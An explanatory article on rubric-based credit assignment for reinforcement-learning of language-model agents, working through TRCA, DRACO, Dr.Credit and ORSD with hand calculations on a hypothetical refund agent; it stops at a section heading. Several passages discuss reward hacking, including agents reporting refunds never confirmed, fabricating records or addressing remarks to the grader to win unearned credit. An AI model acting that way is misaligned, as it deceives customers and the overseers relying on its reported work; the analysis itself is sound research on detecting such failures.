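# Does rubric-based credit assignment for AI agents hold up in new environments and against misleading trajectories?

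## What credit assignment is and how a rubric enters it

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a sequence caused its result. For AI agents that take dozens of actions per task, one recent group of methods assigns credit using rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. A judge, usually a language model, checks the agent's work against the criteria, and a formula turns the judge's verdicts into a separate training signal for each step. Researchers have developed these methods mostly on simulated benchmarks, so it remains unclear whether they still assign credit correctly when the environment changes, and whether an agent can get credit without doing the work.

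A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. In each turn, or step, the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a call to a shop's order system. A program carries out the action and returns an observation, which the model reads before it writes the next action. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

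A hypothetical customer-service agent handles a refund in three steps but gets only the first right. It spends 100 tokens finding the order. It then spends 50 tokens reading the shop's refund rules but misses a clause that applies to this order. It spends the last 50 tokens telling the customer that the refund is confirmed, without checking.

### One score for the whole attempt

Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program or a model scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. In the simplest setup, the only score is an outcome reward, a single number given at the end of the trajectory, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

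A score means little without something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm on which many rubric methods build, compares attempts at the same task with one another. The agent tries the task several times, and attempt number i, with reward R_i, receives the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation come from the rewards of the whole group. The advantage is a signed number that tells training how strongly to make an action more or less likely. As Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, point out, GRPO applies the same A_i to every token of the trajectory.

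Suppose two of four attempts succeed. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets about +2.65 and the seven failures about −0.38 each. (The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by the group size; *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate.) Tasks that the agent nearly always or nearly never solves produce larger advantages, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts as a bias of the method. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

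If the refund trajectory scores above its group's average, with A_i = +1, summing the advantage over tokens gives the lookup 100, the careless reading 50 and the unfounded message 50. Half of the reinforcement therefore goes to the two faulty steps. If the trajectory scores below average, with A_i = −1, training pushes against the lookup twice as hard as against either faulty step, only because it has twice as many tokens.

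Over enough attempts, sound lookups should turn up more often in good trajectories than in bad ones, and many of the errors cancel. But the results are noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the trajectory. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

Long tasks also tend to have few successes to average over. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, early in training. It failed in 96.5% of them, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. An outcome reward treats all the actions in a failed trajectory alike, yet human annotators and a strong language model found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in these failed trajectories. Their definition of "useful" was broad and included actions that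 merely executed properly, so the figure overstates how many actions deserved reinforcement.

Successful trajectories can also contain bad steps. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) concede that in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent can earn the full reward after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. This can happen because the outcome reward depends on the final database, which is correct in this case, and on whether the agent's replies contain the required information.

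### Where the rubric comes in

An outcome reward also requires a way to tell whether the attempt succeeded. Code has unit tests and maths problems have known answers, but customer support and open-ended research mostly have neither, and Gandhi and colleagues observe that building a checker for them is often as hard as the task itself. For τ-bench, the designers rewrote each simulated customer's instructions until only one final state of the database could count as correct. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities, a process that real customers' requests don't go through.

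A rubric replaces the missing checker with criteria that a reader can apply. For the refund agent, the criteria might be "found the right order", "applied every refund rule that covers it" and "saw a confirmation before reporting one". A judge model reads the trajectory and marks each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable. A fixed program can also do this. In TRCA, a language model writes the rubric items before training starts, and training needs no judge model.

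Scoring a trajectory with a rubric does not by itself solve credit assignment. Many rubric methods add the verdicts up into one score for the trajectory and use it in the GRPO formula in place of the outcome reward, so every step in the trajectory still gets the same advantage. *ARCO* (2026) describes this pattern in its review of earlier work on rubric rewards, with a frozen commercial model as the judge. A method can give steps different credit by linking each verdict to the steps behind it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for written reasoning by having the judge tie each criterion to one reasoning step and applying the resulting reward only to that step's tokens. For agents, TRCA, DRACO and *Dr.Credit* (2026) each use a credit rule, a formula that turns verdicts into a separate reward or advantage for each step.

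Replacing a unit test with a rubric gives up an independent check. A unit test can be incomplete, but its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. Where no such test exists, Gandhi and colleagues write, "the judge defines the objective rather than estimating it", and the agent inherits any bias the judge has. They acknowledge that such tasks have no independent signal to show whether the criteria describe the task faithfully.

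### The benchmarks, and what is simulated about them

Four benchmarks recur in this research.

- **ALFWorld**, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020), presents household chores, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, as a text game paired with a 3D simulator of the same rooms.
- **WebShop**, from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is an imitation shopping site with 1.18 million products copied from amazon.com, where the agent must buy an item that fits one of 12,087 written instructions.
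- **AppWorld**, from Trivedi, Khot and colleagues (2024), in *AppWorld*, has 750 everyday tasks that the agent carries out by writing code to operate imitation versions of nine apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify.
- **τ-bench** has the agent serve a customer, played by a language model, under a written company policy, in 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

Each benchmark is simulated in a different way. The rooms in ALFWorld follow programmed rules, so heating an apple always works the same way. WebShop uses real product texts, but its search engine always returns the same results for the same query, and purchases involve no real money. AppWorld's people are fictional, and *ProST* (2025) counts 101 database tables representing around 100 users. In τ-bench, a model plays the customer, and the designers simplified the data and rules from their real counterparts. The simulated customer is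 probably the least realistic part of τ-bench. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that model-played users are unreliable stand-ins for people on this benchmark. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which used human users on the same 165 tasks, also reports that they behave differently from simulated ones.

Skills learned in a simulator can still transfer to real websites. Yao, Chen and colleagues ran agents trained in WebShop on amazon.com and ebay.com, and the agents performed about as well there as in the simulation.

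All four benchmarks come with a program that checks success. AppWorld's, for instance, runs unit tests on the final state of the apps and also looks for what *AppWorld* calls "collateral damage", changes that the task did not call for. Gandhi and colleagues ignore the checker during training, then use it to grade the finished agent. This makes the measurement clean, but it means that rubric methods are tested on tasks where someone could write a checker, even though the argument for using them is based on tasks where no one can.

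### What can change between the benchmark and the world

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions researchers tuned a method on and the conditions where it is later used. Four things can shift, and a method that still works when one changes may fail when another does.

The tasks can be new while everything else stays the same. ALFWorld includes a test of this, with 140 tasks in rooms the agent saw during training and 134 in rooms it did not.

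An environment can have new tools or a new interface. AppWorld reserves a "challenge" set of 417 tasks that involve apps absent from training. These tasks are also harder, so scores on them need a baseline. GPT-4o, with no AppWorld training, solved about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the challenge tasks. ALFWorld shows the effect of the interface more clearly. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent in the text game, where it completed 40% of test tasks in familiar rooms. In the 3D version, where an object detector supplied the descriptions and a controller handled movement, the same agent completed 19%. With perfect object detection and the ability to teleport, it completed 37%. The agent is old and weak by current standards, but most of its loss clearly came from the detector and controller.

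When the judge scores a new agent, a rubric written around another model's mistakes may miss the new agent's. The same can happen during training, because the model changes. Gandhi and colleagues wrote a fixed rubric of 21 criteria from 720 trajectories of their untrained model. Within about 25 training steps, the model was passing around 95% of the verdicts, so the rubric did little to distinguish one trajectory from another.

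Finally, the judge can change, either to save money or because a provider retires a model. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with the agent's own model as judge, the new judge was much more lenient.

### Trajectories that mislead the judge

Some trajectories earn credit for work the agent did not do, even in a familiar environment. A false pass, a verdict that a criterion is met when it is not, can happen in three ways.

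A failed attempt may happen to read well. The refund trajectory, for example, proceeds in a sensible order and ends with good news for the customer. It was not selected for reading well, and another attempt might fail in a way that any judge would notice.

Training on the judge's reward can select for the quality. If the judge accepts the unfounded confirmation, that attempt scores higher than attempts in its group in which the agent admitted it had no confirmation. Its advantage is positive, so such messages become more common in the next round. This is reward hacking, which can happen without anyone intending it. The reward rises without a matching rise in what it was meant to measure.

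Someone can also deliberately write a trajectory to mislead the judge, for example by fabricating a record or adding a remark addressed to the grader. A trajectory is adversarial if training or a person selected its form to gain unearned credit, so a failure that passes by luck is not adversarial. This distinction matters for measurement because a judge that wrongly passes 5% of ordinary failures might pass far more after thousands of training attempts have favored the kinds of failure it passes.

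### Three meanings of "keeps working"

The claim that a credit method keeps working in a new environment could mean that the method still gives credit to the right steps, that training on this credit in the new environment still improves the agent, or that an agent trained on the benchmark does well when it moves elsewhere. Experiments usually measure the last of these, and an agent can do well in a new environment even if the method would credit the wrong steps there.

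Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that with their method, redistributing credit to the wrong steps "can still improve a policy model", and redistributing it to the right ones can fail to. When they trained an agent on random rewards, it succeeded on 74.0% of AppWorld's normal tasks, compared with 69.4% before training and 85.3% with their full method. The gain from random rewards could be luck, since the untrained agent's score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across three runs. What the agents learned gives a better reason for caution. Early in training, many attempts ended because the agent ran out of turns or of room to write. By the end, the agents almost always submitted an answer, with or without step-level credit, though they learned to do so sooner with it. Finishing on time helps in nearly any environment, and an agent can learn to do it from a score for the whole trajectory.

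Checking whether credit goes to the right steps requires examining the steps themselves. For the refund agent, that could mean restarting from just before it read the rules, having it read them properly, and seeing whether the customer gets the correct answer. Zhang treats a judge's verdicts as proxies for this kind of evidence until someone has calibrated them against it.

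## Three rules that turn rubric verdicts into credit for steps

TRCA, DRACO and Dr.Credit differ in their criteria, judge and credit rule. These differences determine what a developer would have to rebuild or accept without checking to use each method in a new environment.

### Fixed tests for each step

TRCA's judge is a set of small programs. Before training, Zhang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, to write 15 yes-or-no tests for each benchmark, five in each of three categories.

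- **Evidence** tests check whether a step revealed something relevant to the task, such as where a needed object is.
- **Execution** tests check whether a step completed an operation that the task requires, such as picking the object up.
- **Invalidity** tests check for actions that the environment can't parse or rejects, or that repeat an earlier action to no effect.

Two more programs connect these general tests to a particular step. A parser reads the task instruction and fills in the blanks. For "find two pencils and put them in a drawer", the object is a pencil, the quantity is two and the destination is a drawer. An adapter then turns the environment's raw response into a list of facts, such as what the agent is holding. A test returns 1 if the facts clearly satisfy its condition and 0 otherwise. In the pencil task, one execution test returns 1 when the agent picks up a second pencil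 whose ID differs from the first. These programs take little compute to run, and the same facts always produce the same verdict.

Each category has a reward budget, which its tests share equally. With a budget of 1 and five tests, each test is worth 0.2. The foundational reward for step t, F_t, is the total value of the evidence and execution tests the step meets, minus the total value of the invalidity tests it triggers.

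The foundational reward has an obvious weakness, which is that an agent can collect it repeatedly for the same discovery. TRCA therefore adds a breakthrough reward that counts only first times. Let Φ_t be the total value of the evidence and execution tests that the attempt has met at least once by step t. The breakthrough reward is the increase in this cumulative coverage:

B_t = Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)

A test can raise Φ only once, so the breakthrough rewards for a whole attempt can't exceed the evidence and execution budgets combined, however long the attempt runs. TRCA mixes the two rewards:

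r_t = (1 − λ) × F_t + λ × B_t, with λ = 0.8

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rewards with four steps. The agent sees an apple, picks it up, looks again at where the apple was and then sends a malformed command. If each test is worth 0.2, seeing the apple and picking it up earn 0.2 each, because both rewards apply in full. The second look earns only 0.04, all from the foundational reward. The malformed command earns −0.04.

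The mix therefore cuts the penalty for invalid actions to a fifth of its original size, and at λ = 1 the penalty would disappear. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 92.0% at λ = 0.8 and 88.3% at λ = 1. The mix also leaves some room for repetition, since five more looks would earn as much as one new discovery unless an invalidity test flagged them.

These rewards are not yet advantages. TRCA first adds up everything that follows a step, shrinking later rewards by 5% for each step of delay:

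G_t = sum over k ≥ t of 0.95^(k−t) × (r_k + outcome reward at step k)

The outcome reward is zero until the last step. If the apple attempt fails after its four steps, the values of G are about 0.39, 0.20, 0.00 and −0.04. The first step scores highest because it also gets credit for the successful pickup that followed.

TRCA then compares G_t with the values for other steps in similar situations during the same group of attempts. In WebShop, these could be steps on the same product page with the same options selected. TRCA subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation to get a step-level advantage, which it adds to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. When every attempt fails, the GRPO part is zero, but the step-level part can still favor one action over another. If a step has nothing to compare it with, its step-level advantage is zero.

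Training therefore uses the true outcome twice, through the GRPO advantage and through the last reward in G_t, whereas the tests don't use it at all.

### How much of TRCA belongs to the benchmark

The formulas, the three categories and the prompt for writing tests can move to a new environment unchanged, but the 15 tests, the parser, the adapter and the definition of a similar situation have to be rebuilt. A language model can write the tests in one call, but they are useless without an adapter that extracts the right facts.

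The tests also contain much of the information that a success checker would. In Zhang and colleagues' WebShop example, the last execution test requires a purchase whose product, options and price all match the instruction, which is also the condition for success. The last execution test in the pencil example also describes the finished task. TRCA in effect splits a checker into smaller checks. This is sensible when the environment reports structured facts, but it helps less on tasks where nobody can write a checker. The difficulty varies even among TRCA's own benchmarks, since a program can easily check that a price is below $50, but recognizing that a retrieved passage states a fact relevant to a question, as the tests for search tasks require, is much harder.

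Some knowledge of the benchmark may enter less visibly. One test in the pencil example rewards going to desk 1, sidetable 1 or drawer 1. The room also has a bed, a shelf, a garbage can and a second drawer. The instruction never mentions a desk or a side table, yet the agent finds the pencils there. Zhang and colleagues say that the tests can't access hidden states, but they let the parser use "fixed benchmark metadata" as well as the instruction. The list of places presumably came from that metadata, and a new environment might not have anything like it.

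The example's verdicts don't quite follow its own tests either. The agent meets the location test's condition when it returns to the desk but gets no execution credit, although it does get credit when it later returns to the drawer. This is odd for a deterministic program, so it seems worth checking the code's actual verdicts before relying on the written tests.

For the refund agent, TRCA could test whether the order system had recorded a refund before the agent announced one. The agent's careless reading of the rules page would be harder to catch, because the page came back intact and the mistake happened in the agent's reasoning, which TRCA's tests don't cover. TRCA also applies its advantage only to the action tokens, so the update leaves out the faulty reasoning.

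### One score divided among the steps

DRACO replaces the programs with a language model judge, GPT-5.4 in the main experiments, and writes new criteria throughout training. For each task, the agent makes six attempts. The judge first proposes up to 15 criteria from the instruction, then reads each attempt and proposes up to 10 more, focusing on what that attempt got wrong. Another call merges the proposals into a list of at most 24. After the judge has scored all six attempts, a program drops every criterion that none of them failed, because it can't separate better attempts from worse ones.

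Most of the resulting criteria are narrow. Gandhi and colleagues counted 6,245 distinct criteria over one training run with 90 tasks, and 84.4% of the criteria were each specific to a single task. For a task in which the agent had to follow every indie artist in the user's playlists, the criteria included "Deduplicates artists before follow" and "Only own playlists used". A fixed rubric for all 90 tasks could not be so specific. The drawback is that the same behavior can be judged by different criteria at different points in training.

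The judge reads each attempt as a single text containing what the agent wrote and what the environment returned. If a criterion concerns error recovery and no error occurred, the prompt requires a verdict of "not applicable", so the agent gets no credit for that criterion. If it is unclear whether a fail or "not applicable" is correct, the prompt instructs the judge to prefer a fail.

In a separate call, the judge then decides which steps were responsible for each verdict. The prompt defines a responsible step as one that would have changed the verdict if it had been removed or altered. The judge has to guess, because nobody actually removes or alters any steps. Every pass or fail must cite at least one step, even if the criterion concerns something the agent never did. In that case, the judge picks the step where the omission mattered most. The judge can also overturn the original verdict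 during this call.

Six attempts take about 20 judge calls. Over 100 training updates, the judge cost $1,607, whereas TRCA needs only one call per benchmark, before training begins.

The formulas themselves are simple. If an attempt passes p criteria and fails f, its reward is

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

Criteria marked "not applicable" don't count toward R, which is zero if no criterion applies. The GRPO formula then turns R into the advantage A, and the calculation never uses the true outcome.

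DRACO then divides A among the steps. If p_j passed criteria and f_j failed criteria cite step j, the quality of that step is

Q_j = p_j / (p_j + f_j)

A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight of a step depends on whether the attempt did better or worse than its group:

w_j = Q_j if A ≥ 0, and w_j = 1 − Q_j if A < 0

In a better-than-average attempt, good steps therefore get most of the reinforcement. In a worse-than-average one, bad steps get most of the suppression. Finally, with n_j tokens in step j and N tokens in all the steps together, every token in step j gets the advantage

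a_j = A × N × w_j / (n_j × Σw)

where Σw is the sum of the weights. Multiplying a_j by n_j gives the step's total push, A × N × w_j / Σw, which doesn't depend on the step's length. Padding a step with extra words therefore doesn't increase its share. The totals for all steps add up to A × N, exactly the amount that plain GRPO would have applied to the same tokens.

### The refund example with correct verdicts

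In this example, the refund agent from before is graded on four criteria. It passes "found the right order", and that verdict cites the first step. It passes "opened the refund rules" but fails "applied every rule that covers the order", and both verdicts cite the second step. It fails "saw a confirmation before reporting one", and that verdict cites the third step. The step qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0, and R is zero.

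An attempt with R = 0 can still score above its group's average. If another attempt also scores 0 and two more fail every criterion, scoring −1, the mean is −0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and A is +1. The weights add up to 1.5, so each token of the lookup gets 1 × 200 × 1 / (100 × 1.5) = 1.33. The table also shows the result for A = −1, which could happen in a stronger group where each criterion was still failed by at least one other attempt.

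| Step | Tokens | Quality | Credit per token, A = +1 | Step total, A = +1 | Credit per token, A = −1 | Step total, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the order | 100 | 1 | 1.33 | 133 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading the rules | 50 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 67 | −1.33 | −67 |
| Confirming the refund | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 | −133 |
| Whole attempt | 200 | | | 200 | | −200 |

DRACO clearly improves on GRPO here. It gives the two faulty steps a third of the reinforcement rather than half, and it does not penalize the lookup when the attempt loses.

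But the careless reading's total reinforcement rises from 50 to 67, because the formula keeps the overall push at 200 and redistributes the credit taken from the confirmation. The unfounded confirmation gets zero in the winning attempt, so training does not push against it. DRACO never gives a step the opposite sign to A. Gandhi and colleagues consider this a safeguard, since a mistaken judge can't make training suppress part of an attempt that it is otherwise reinforcing. However, the same rule prevents a correct judge from getting a bad step suppressed in such an attempt.

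Dropping criteria can also remove the protection for good steps. Suppose every other attempt also found the right order and opened the rules. No attempt failed those two criteria, so the program drops them. Only the two failed criteria remain, and they give the second and third steps a quality of zero. The lookup now has no citation, so it inherits the average quality, which is also zero. If A is −1, each of the three steps gets a total of −67. Training then discourages the lookup, even though the lookup was sound and every verdict was correct.

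More generally, DRACO can distinguish between steps only when an attempt has both passes and failures among the surviving criteria. Gandhi and colleagues found that it could not do so for 48.1% of attempts, averaged over training. With a fixed rubric, the figure was 76.4%. They describe the update in these cases as identical to plain GRPO, but their formula gives something slightly different when all the criteria pass. Each step gets an equal total, so in the winning refund attempt the lookup would get 0.67 per token and the two shorter steps 1.33. The two methods coincide only if all the steps are equally long. (When the formula would divide by zero, as when a winning attempt fails every criterion, DRACO does return to plain GRPO.)

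A real attempt that Gandhi and colleagues traced shows how little evidence a step's quality may rest on. The attempt had seven steps and failed three of its five criteria, but it still beat its group's average. The first two steps got the maximum quality of 1 from a single broad criterion that cited six steps. No criterion cited the last step, so it inherited a quality of 0.61, higher than four steps that the judge had assessed. Across the run, the median step was cited by only one criterion, so one verdict often decides whether a step gets full credit or none.

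Credit also depends on how an attempt is divided into steps. If the refund agent had split its lookup into two equally good steps, the lookup's combined share in the winning attempt would have risen from 133 to 160, and the reading's share would have fallen. In AppWorld, a step is one block of code, but the agent still decides how much work to put in each block.

DRACO needs very little from the environment compared with TRCA. The agent only has to produce a readable text and recognizable steps. The developer instead has to trust the judge, which writes the criteria, applies them and identifies the responsible steps.

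### Credit for new evidence

Dr.Credit is for agents that research a question on the web and then write a report. The agent's two tools are Search, which returns links with short snippets, and Visit, which returns relevant content from a page. The criteria come from DeepRubric, a dataset that pairs research questions with rubrics for the final report. The criteria describe what a good report should contain, so training doesn't require a reference answer.

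A judge can check a finished report against such criteria, but a page visit doesn't satisfy a criterion by itself. It can only supply evidence. *Dr.Credit* therefore keeps a separate history for each criterion, listing the supporting points that the agent has already found. After each visit, the judge, a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model, compares the page with these histories. For criterion k at turn t, it gives a score g_(t,k) of 0 for no new support, 0.2 for partial new support and 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The credit for the visit is the sum of these scores, with a maximum of 1:

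c_t = min(1, sum over k of g_(t,k))

The judge then adds the new points to the histories, H_(t+1,k) = H_(t,k) ∪ ΔH_(t,k), so the agent can't get credit again for finding the same facts on another page.

The histories change many scores. *Dr.Credit* tested this by having the judge score the same visits with and without them. For an agent trained with GRPO, 20.9% of the visits that got the top score without a history fell to zero when the judge could see what the agent had already found. The figure was 12.0% for the agent trained with Dr.Credit, which presumably repeated itself less.

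When a visited page earns credit, the search that found it gets the same credit. A program identifies the search by matching the page's address with earlier search results. For results that the agent never opens, the judge reads the snippets and adds 0.1 to the search's credit for each criterion that a snippet supports. A search's total credit also has a maximum of 1. This link between steps is more reliable than DRACO's citations because the agent can open only pages that an earlier search returned. The visit therefore depended on that search, unless another search returned the same page.

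For example, a search might return three pages. The first partially supports one criterion and provides valuable evidence for another, so visiting it earns 0.7. The second repeats the same facts and earns 0. The agent doesn't open the third, but its snippet supports one criterion and earns 0.1. The search therefore earns 0.7 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.8.

To turn these credits into advantages, Dr.Credit subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, calculated over every tool turn in the group of attempts. It then adds the result to the advantage from the final report:

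advantage of a tool turn = A_outcome + (c_t − mean) / standard deviation

The final report gets only A_outcome. If the three credits in the example are typical of the group, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.36. In an attempt with A_outcome = +1, the search gets about 1.84, the first visit 1.56 and the redundant visit −0.40. So training discourages a wasted step inside a successful attempt, which DRACO's rule can't do. For the same reason, a wrong verdict can make training discourage a good step.

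The outcome advantage doesn't require a true outcome either, because the same judge model scores the report. Meeting the rubric accounts for 70% of the reward, citations for 15%, and format, the number of search calls and length for 5% each.

Several numbers in the method look arbitrary, such as 0.2 for partial support and 0.1 for a snippet. *Dr.Credit* tested other values on 32,966 recorded turns, and at least 96.6% of the combined advantages kept their sign. But the settings behind that figure were selected for their stability from 53 configurations, which makes it weaker evidence that the exact values don't matter. The test also left the agent's behavior fixed, so it can't show how training would have gone with different values.

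How far back to pass credit was a more important choice. Giving every earlier turn a share that shrank the further back it was produced lower average scores than crediting only the search that had found the page.

Dr.Credit scores what a tool returned rather than what the agent did with it. If a similar system trained the refund agent, opening the refund rules would earn credit because the page contained the relevant clause, even though the agent missed it. Only the outcome advantage could penalize that mistake. *Dr.Credit* presents this as a strength, since a badly written report shouldn't discourage good research. The approach suits tasks where the main difficulty is finding information. A customer-service agent's important steps often change something rather than look something up, so a developer would have to decide what counts as new support.

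The agent's own words can still influence the judging indirectly. When the agent visits a page, it states a goal, and a model uses that goal to select the evidence the judge will read.

### Credit for single tokens

*Using Experience Twice* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORSD, a method that uses a rubric to adjust the credit for individual tokens. The agent's own model reads eight attempts at a task, without seeing their rewards, and writes four alternative rubrics. A separate, frozen model scores every attempt on every criterion. ORSD averages each attempt's scores within each rubric, then keeps the rubric whose ranking of the attempts best matches their ranking by outcome reward, as measured by Spearman correlation.

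No judge then has to say which step was responsible. ORSD puts the chosen rubric in the agent's prompt and recalculates the probability of each token the agent has already written. The difference in log-probability, Δ, adjusts the ordinary GRPO advantage:

A_token = A + 0.01 × Δ

where Δ = log P(token, with the rubric) − log P(token, without it). A token that becomes more likely when the model can see the rubric gets a little more credit. If its probability doubles, Δ is about 0.69 and the advantage rises by 0.007. For most tokens the adjustment will be tiny beside an outcome advantage of around 1.

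ORSD chooses rubrics by how well they agree with outcomes, so it is likely to reject a rubric that consistently ranks failures above successes in favor of a better one. DRACO has no such check. But ORSD selects whole rubrics, so a bad criterion can survive if the rest of the rubric is good, and with only eight attempts a rubric can match the ranking by luck. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the correlation is undefined and the outcomes can't guide the choice. This can happen on ALFWorld, where Wu and colleagues use success-or-failure rewards, when a task is very easy or very hard for the agent.

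### What each method depends on

| Method | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | What the judge reads | Does training need true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRCA | A language model, once per benchmark before training; a parser fills in the task's details | Fixed programs | One action at a time, with the state before it and the environment's response | Yes, alongside the rubric rewards |
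| DRACO | The judge model, from the instruction and each new group of attempts | The judge model, which also names the responsible steps | The whole attempt, including what the agent wrote | No |
| Dr.Credit | The DeepRubric dataset supplies them with each question | A judge model; a program links visits to searches | Page evidence and the history for each criterion, search snippets, and the final report | No; the judge's score for the report takes their place |
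| ORSD | The agent's own model, from each new group of attempts | A frozen model scores the attempts; the agent's token probabilities set the credit | The whole attempt | Yes, to choose the rubric and to set the main advantage |

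## What a wrong verdict does to the credit

A credit rule applies the same formula to wrong and right verdicts, so a judge's mistakes reinforce some steps and suppress others. The harm from one mistake depends on the rule. The examples below are hand calculations that apply the published formulas to wrong verdicts, not experimental results.

### One false pass in DRACO

Suppose the judge wrongly passes the refund agent on "saw a confirmation before reporting one". The quality of the third step then rises from 0 to 1. If the attempt's advantage A stays the same, the credit per token changes as follows.

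| Step | Correct verdicts, A = +1 | One false pass, A = +1 | Correct verdicts, A = −1 | One false pass, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the order | 1.33 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading the rules | 1.33 | 0.8 | −1.33 | −4 |
| Confirming the refund | 0 | 1.6 | −2.67 | 0 |

In the winning attempt, the unfounded confirmation now gets more credit per token than any other step. Its total is 80 out of 200, compared with 50 under plain GRPO, so a single wrong verdict makes step credit worse than plain GRPO on this step. In the losing attempt, the error removes all blame from the confirmation and triples the blame on the careless reading.

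A false fail can do just as much damage. If the judge wrongly fails "found the right order" in the winning attempt, the lookup and the confirmation both have a quality of 0, so the careless reading, with a quality of 0.5, receives all 200.

DRACO limits the size of these errors. The step totals always add up to A × N, so for a given A no verdict can increase the total credit, and no single step can receive more than all of it. But the verdicts alone decide how the credit is divided, so a wrong verdict can send it to the wrong step. The limit also applies to totals rather than tokens, so a 50-token step that received all the credit for a 5,000-token attempt would get 100 times the usual credit on each token. Gandhi and colleagues note that the rule conserves the sum of the advantages but not the resulting change to the model, and they concede that "an adversarially wrong judge can still hurt".

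In practice A also changes, because it is computed from the same verdicts. Suppose the refund attempt has a reward of 0 and the other three attempts in its group have 0.5, 0 and 0. The refund attempt's advantage is −0.58, and each token of the confirmation gets −1.54. The false pass raises the attempt's reward to 0.5 and its advantage to +1, so each token of the confirmation gets +1.6. DRACO's guarantee that no step gets the opposite sign to A still holds, but A has changed sign. The error also changes the other attempts' advantages, because it changes the group's mean and standard deviation. The best of them has its advantage cut from +1.73 to +1, although the judge scored it correctly.

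DRACO drops criteria that no attempt failed, so a false pass can remove a criterion. If only the refund attempt reported a confirmation it hadn't seen, wrongly passing that attempt removes the criterion for the whole group. The confirmation step then has no citation and gets the average quality of the other two steps, 0.75.

### Repeated credit in TRCA

TRCA uses programs as its judge, so a wrong verdict usually means a test is too loose or the adapter has misread the environment's response. For example, an adapter for the refund agent might treat "refund requested" as "refund issued".

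The breakthrough reward limits the credit from such a mistake, because the rewards for a whole attempt add up to its final coverage, which a faulty test can raise only once. The foundational reward has no such limit over a whole attempt. If four evidence tests share a budget of 1 and λ = 0.8, a first discovery earns 0.25 and each repeat earns 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so ten repeats earn 0.5, twice as much as the discovery.

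Those figures leave out discounting and normalization. Discounting limits the total reward from repetition. If later rewards shrink by 5% per step, endless repetition is worth at most 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1 at the step where it begins, which is still as much as a success reward of 1. An invalidity test may also catch the repeats, but if the invalidity tests have the same budget and number, the penalty only cancels the 0.05, leaving the repeated action with a net reward of zero instead of a negative one.

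Normalization makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rewards stay within the budgets, but training uses advantages instead. TRCA computes these by dividing by the standard deviation among comparable steps. If two steps in the same situation have returns of 0.05 and 0, their step-level advantages are +1 and −1. A tiny unearned reward can therefore affect training as much as a large one when nothing else separates the steps. This is most likely in groups with no successful attempt, where the outcome gives no signal.

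Because only the first time a condition is met counts toward coverage, a false positive can reduce the reward for the real discovery. If a test wrongly returns 1 at step 3 and the agent actually meets the condition at step 9, step 9 receives 0.05 instead of 0.25. The wrong reward is also included in the returns for earlier steps, so the steps that led up to the mistake get some credit too.

### Repeats that Dr.Credit has to recognize

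Dr.Credit's history is meant to stop an agent from receiving credit twice for the same evidence. A filter handles exact duplicates of a page, but the judge has to recognize when two different pages contain the same facts. Its prompt tells it to look for new meaning rather than new wording. The prompt also allows further credit for a stronger source, a more precise value or an important qualification, and the judge has to decide what meets those criteria.

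In the earlier search example, the second page repeated the first and earned 0, which gave that visit an advantage of −0.40 in a successful attempt. If the judge misses the repetition and awards 0.7 again, the visit's advantage becomes about 1.56, the same as for the visit that found the evidence. The advantage of the search that returned both pages also rises, from 1.84 to about 2.40, because the search shares the credit of the visits it led to. Both new values assume that the group's mean and standard deviation stay fixed, which is reasonable when a group contains dozens of tool turns.

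If the judge wrongly passes a page on a first visit, it adds the supposed evidence to the history. When the agent later finds a page that really supports the point, the judge may treat that evidence as already found. For search snippets, the judge neither reads nor updates the history, and nothing in the published rule stops the same unopened result from earning credit in two searches.

In an ablation in *Dr.Credit*, training without the history lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 3.0 points, while removing the step-level credit altogether lowered it by 3.5. Without protection against repeats, the step credit therefore added only about half a point. When the judge rescored the same visits with the history in view, some of the judge's scores fell and others rose. An earlier fact can make a later one more useful, but some of these increases may be noise in the judge's scoring.

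### Random and one-sided errors

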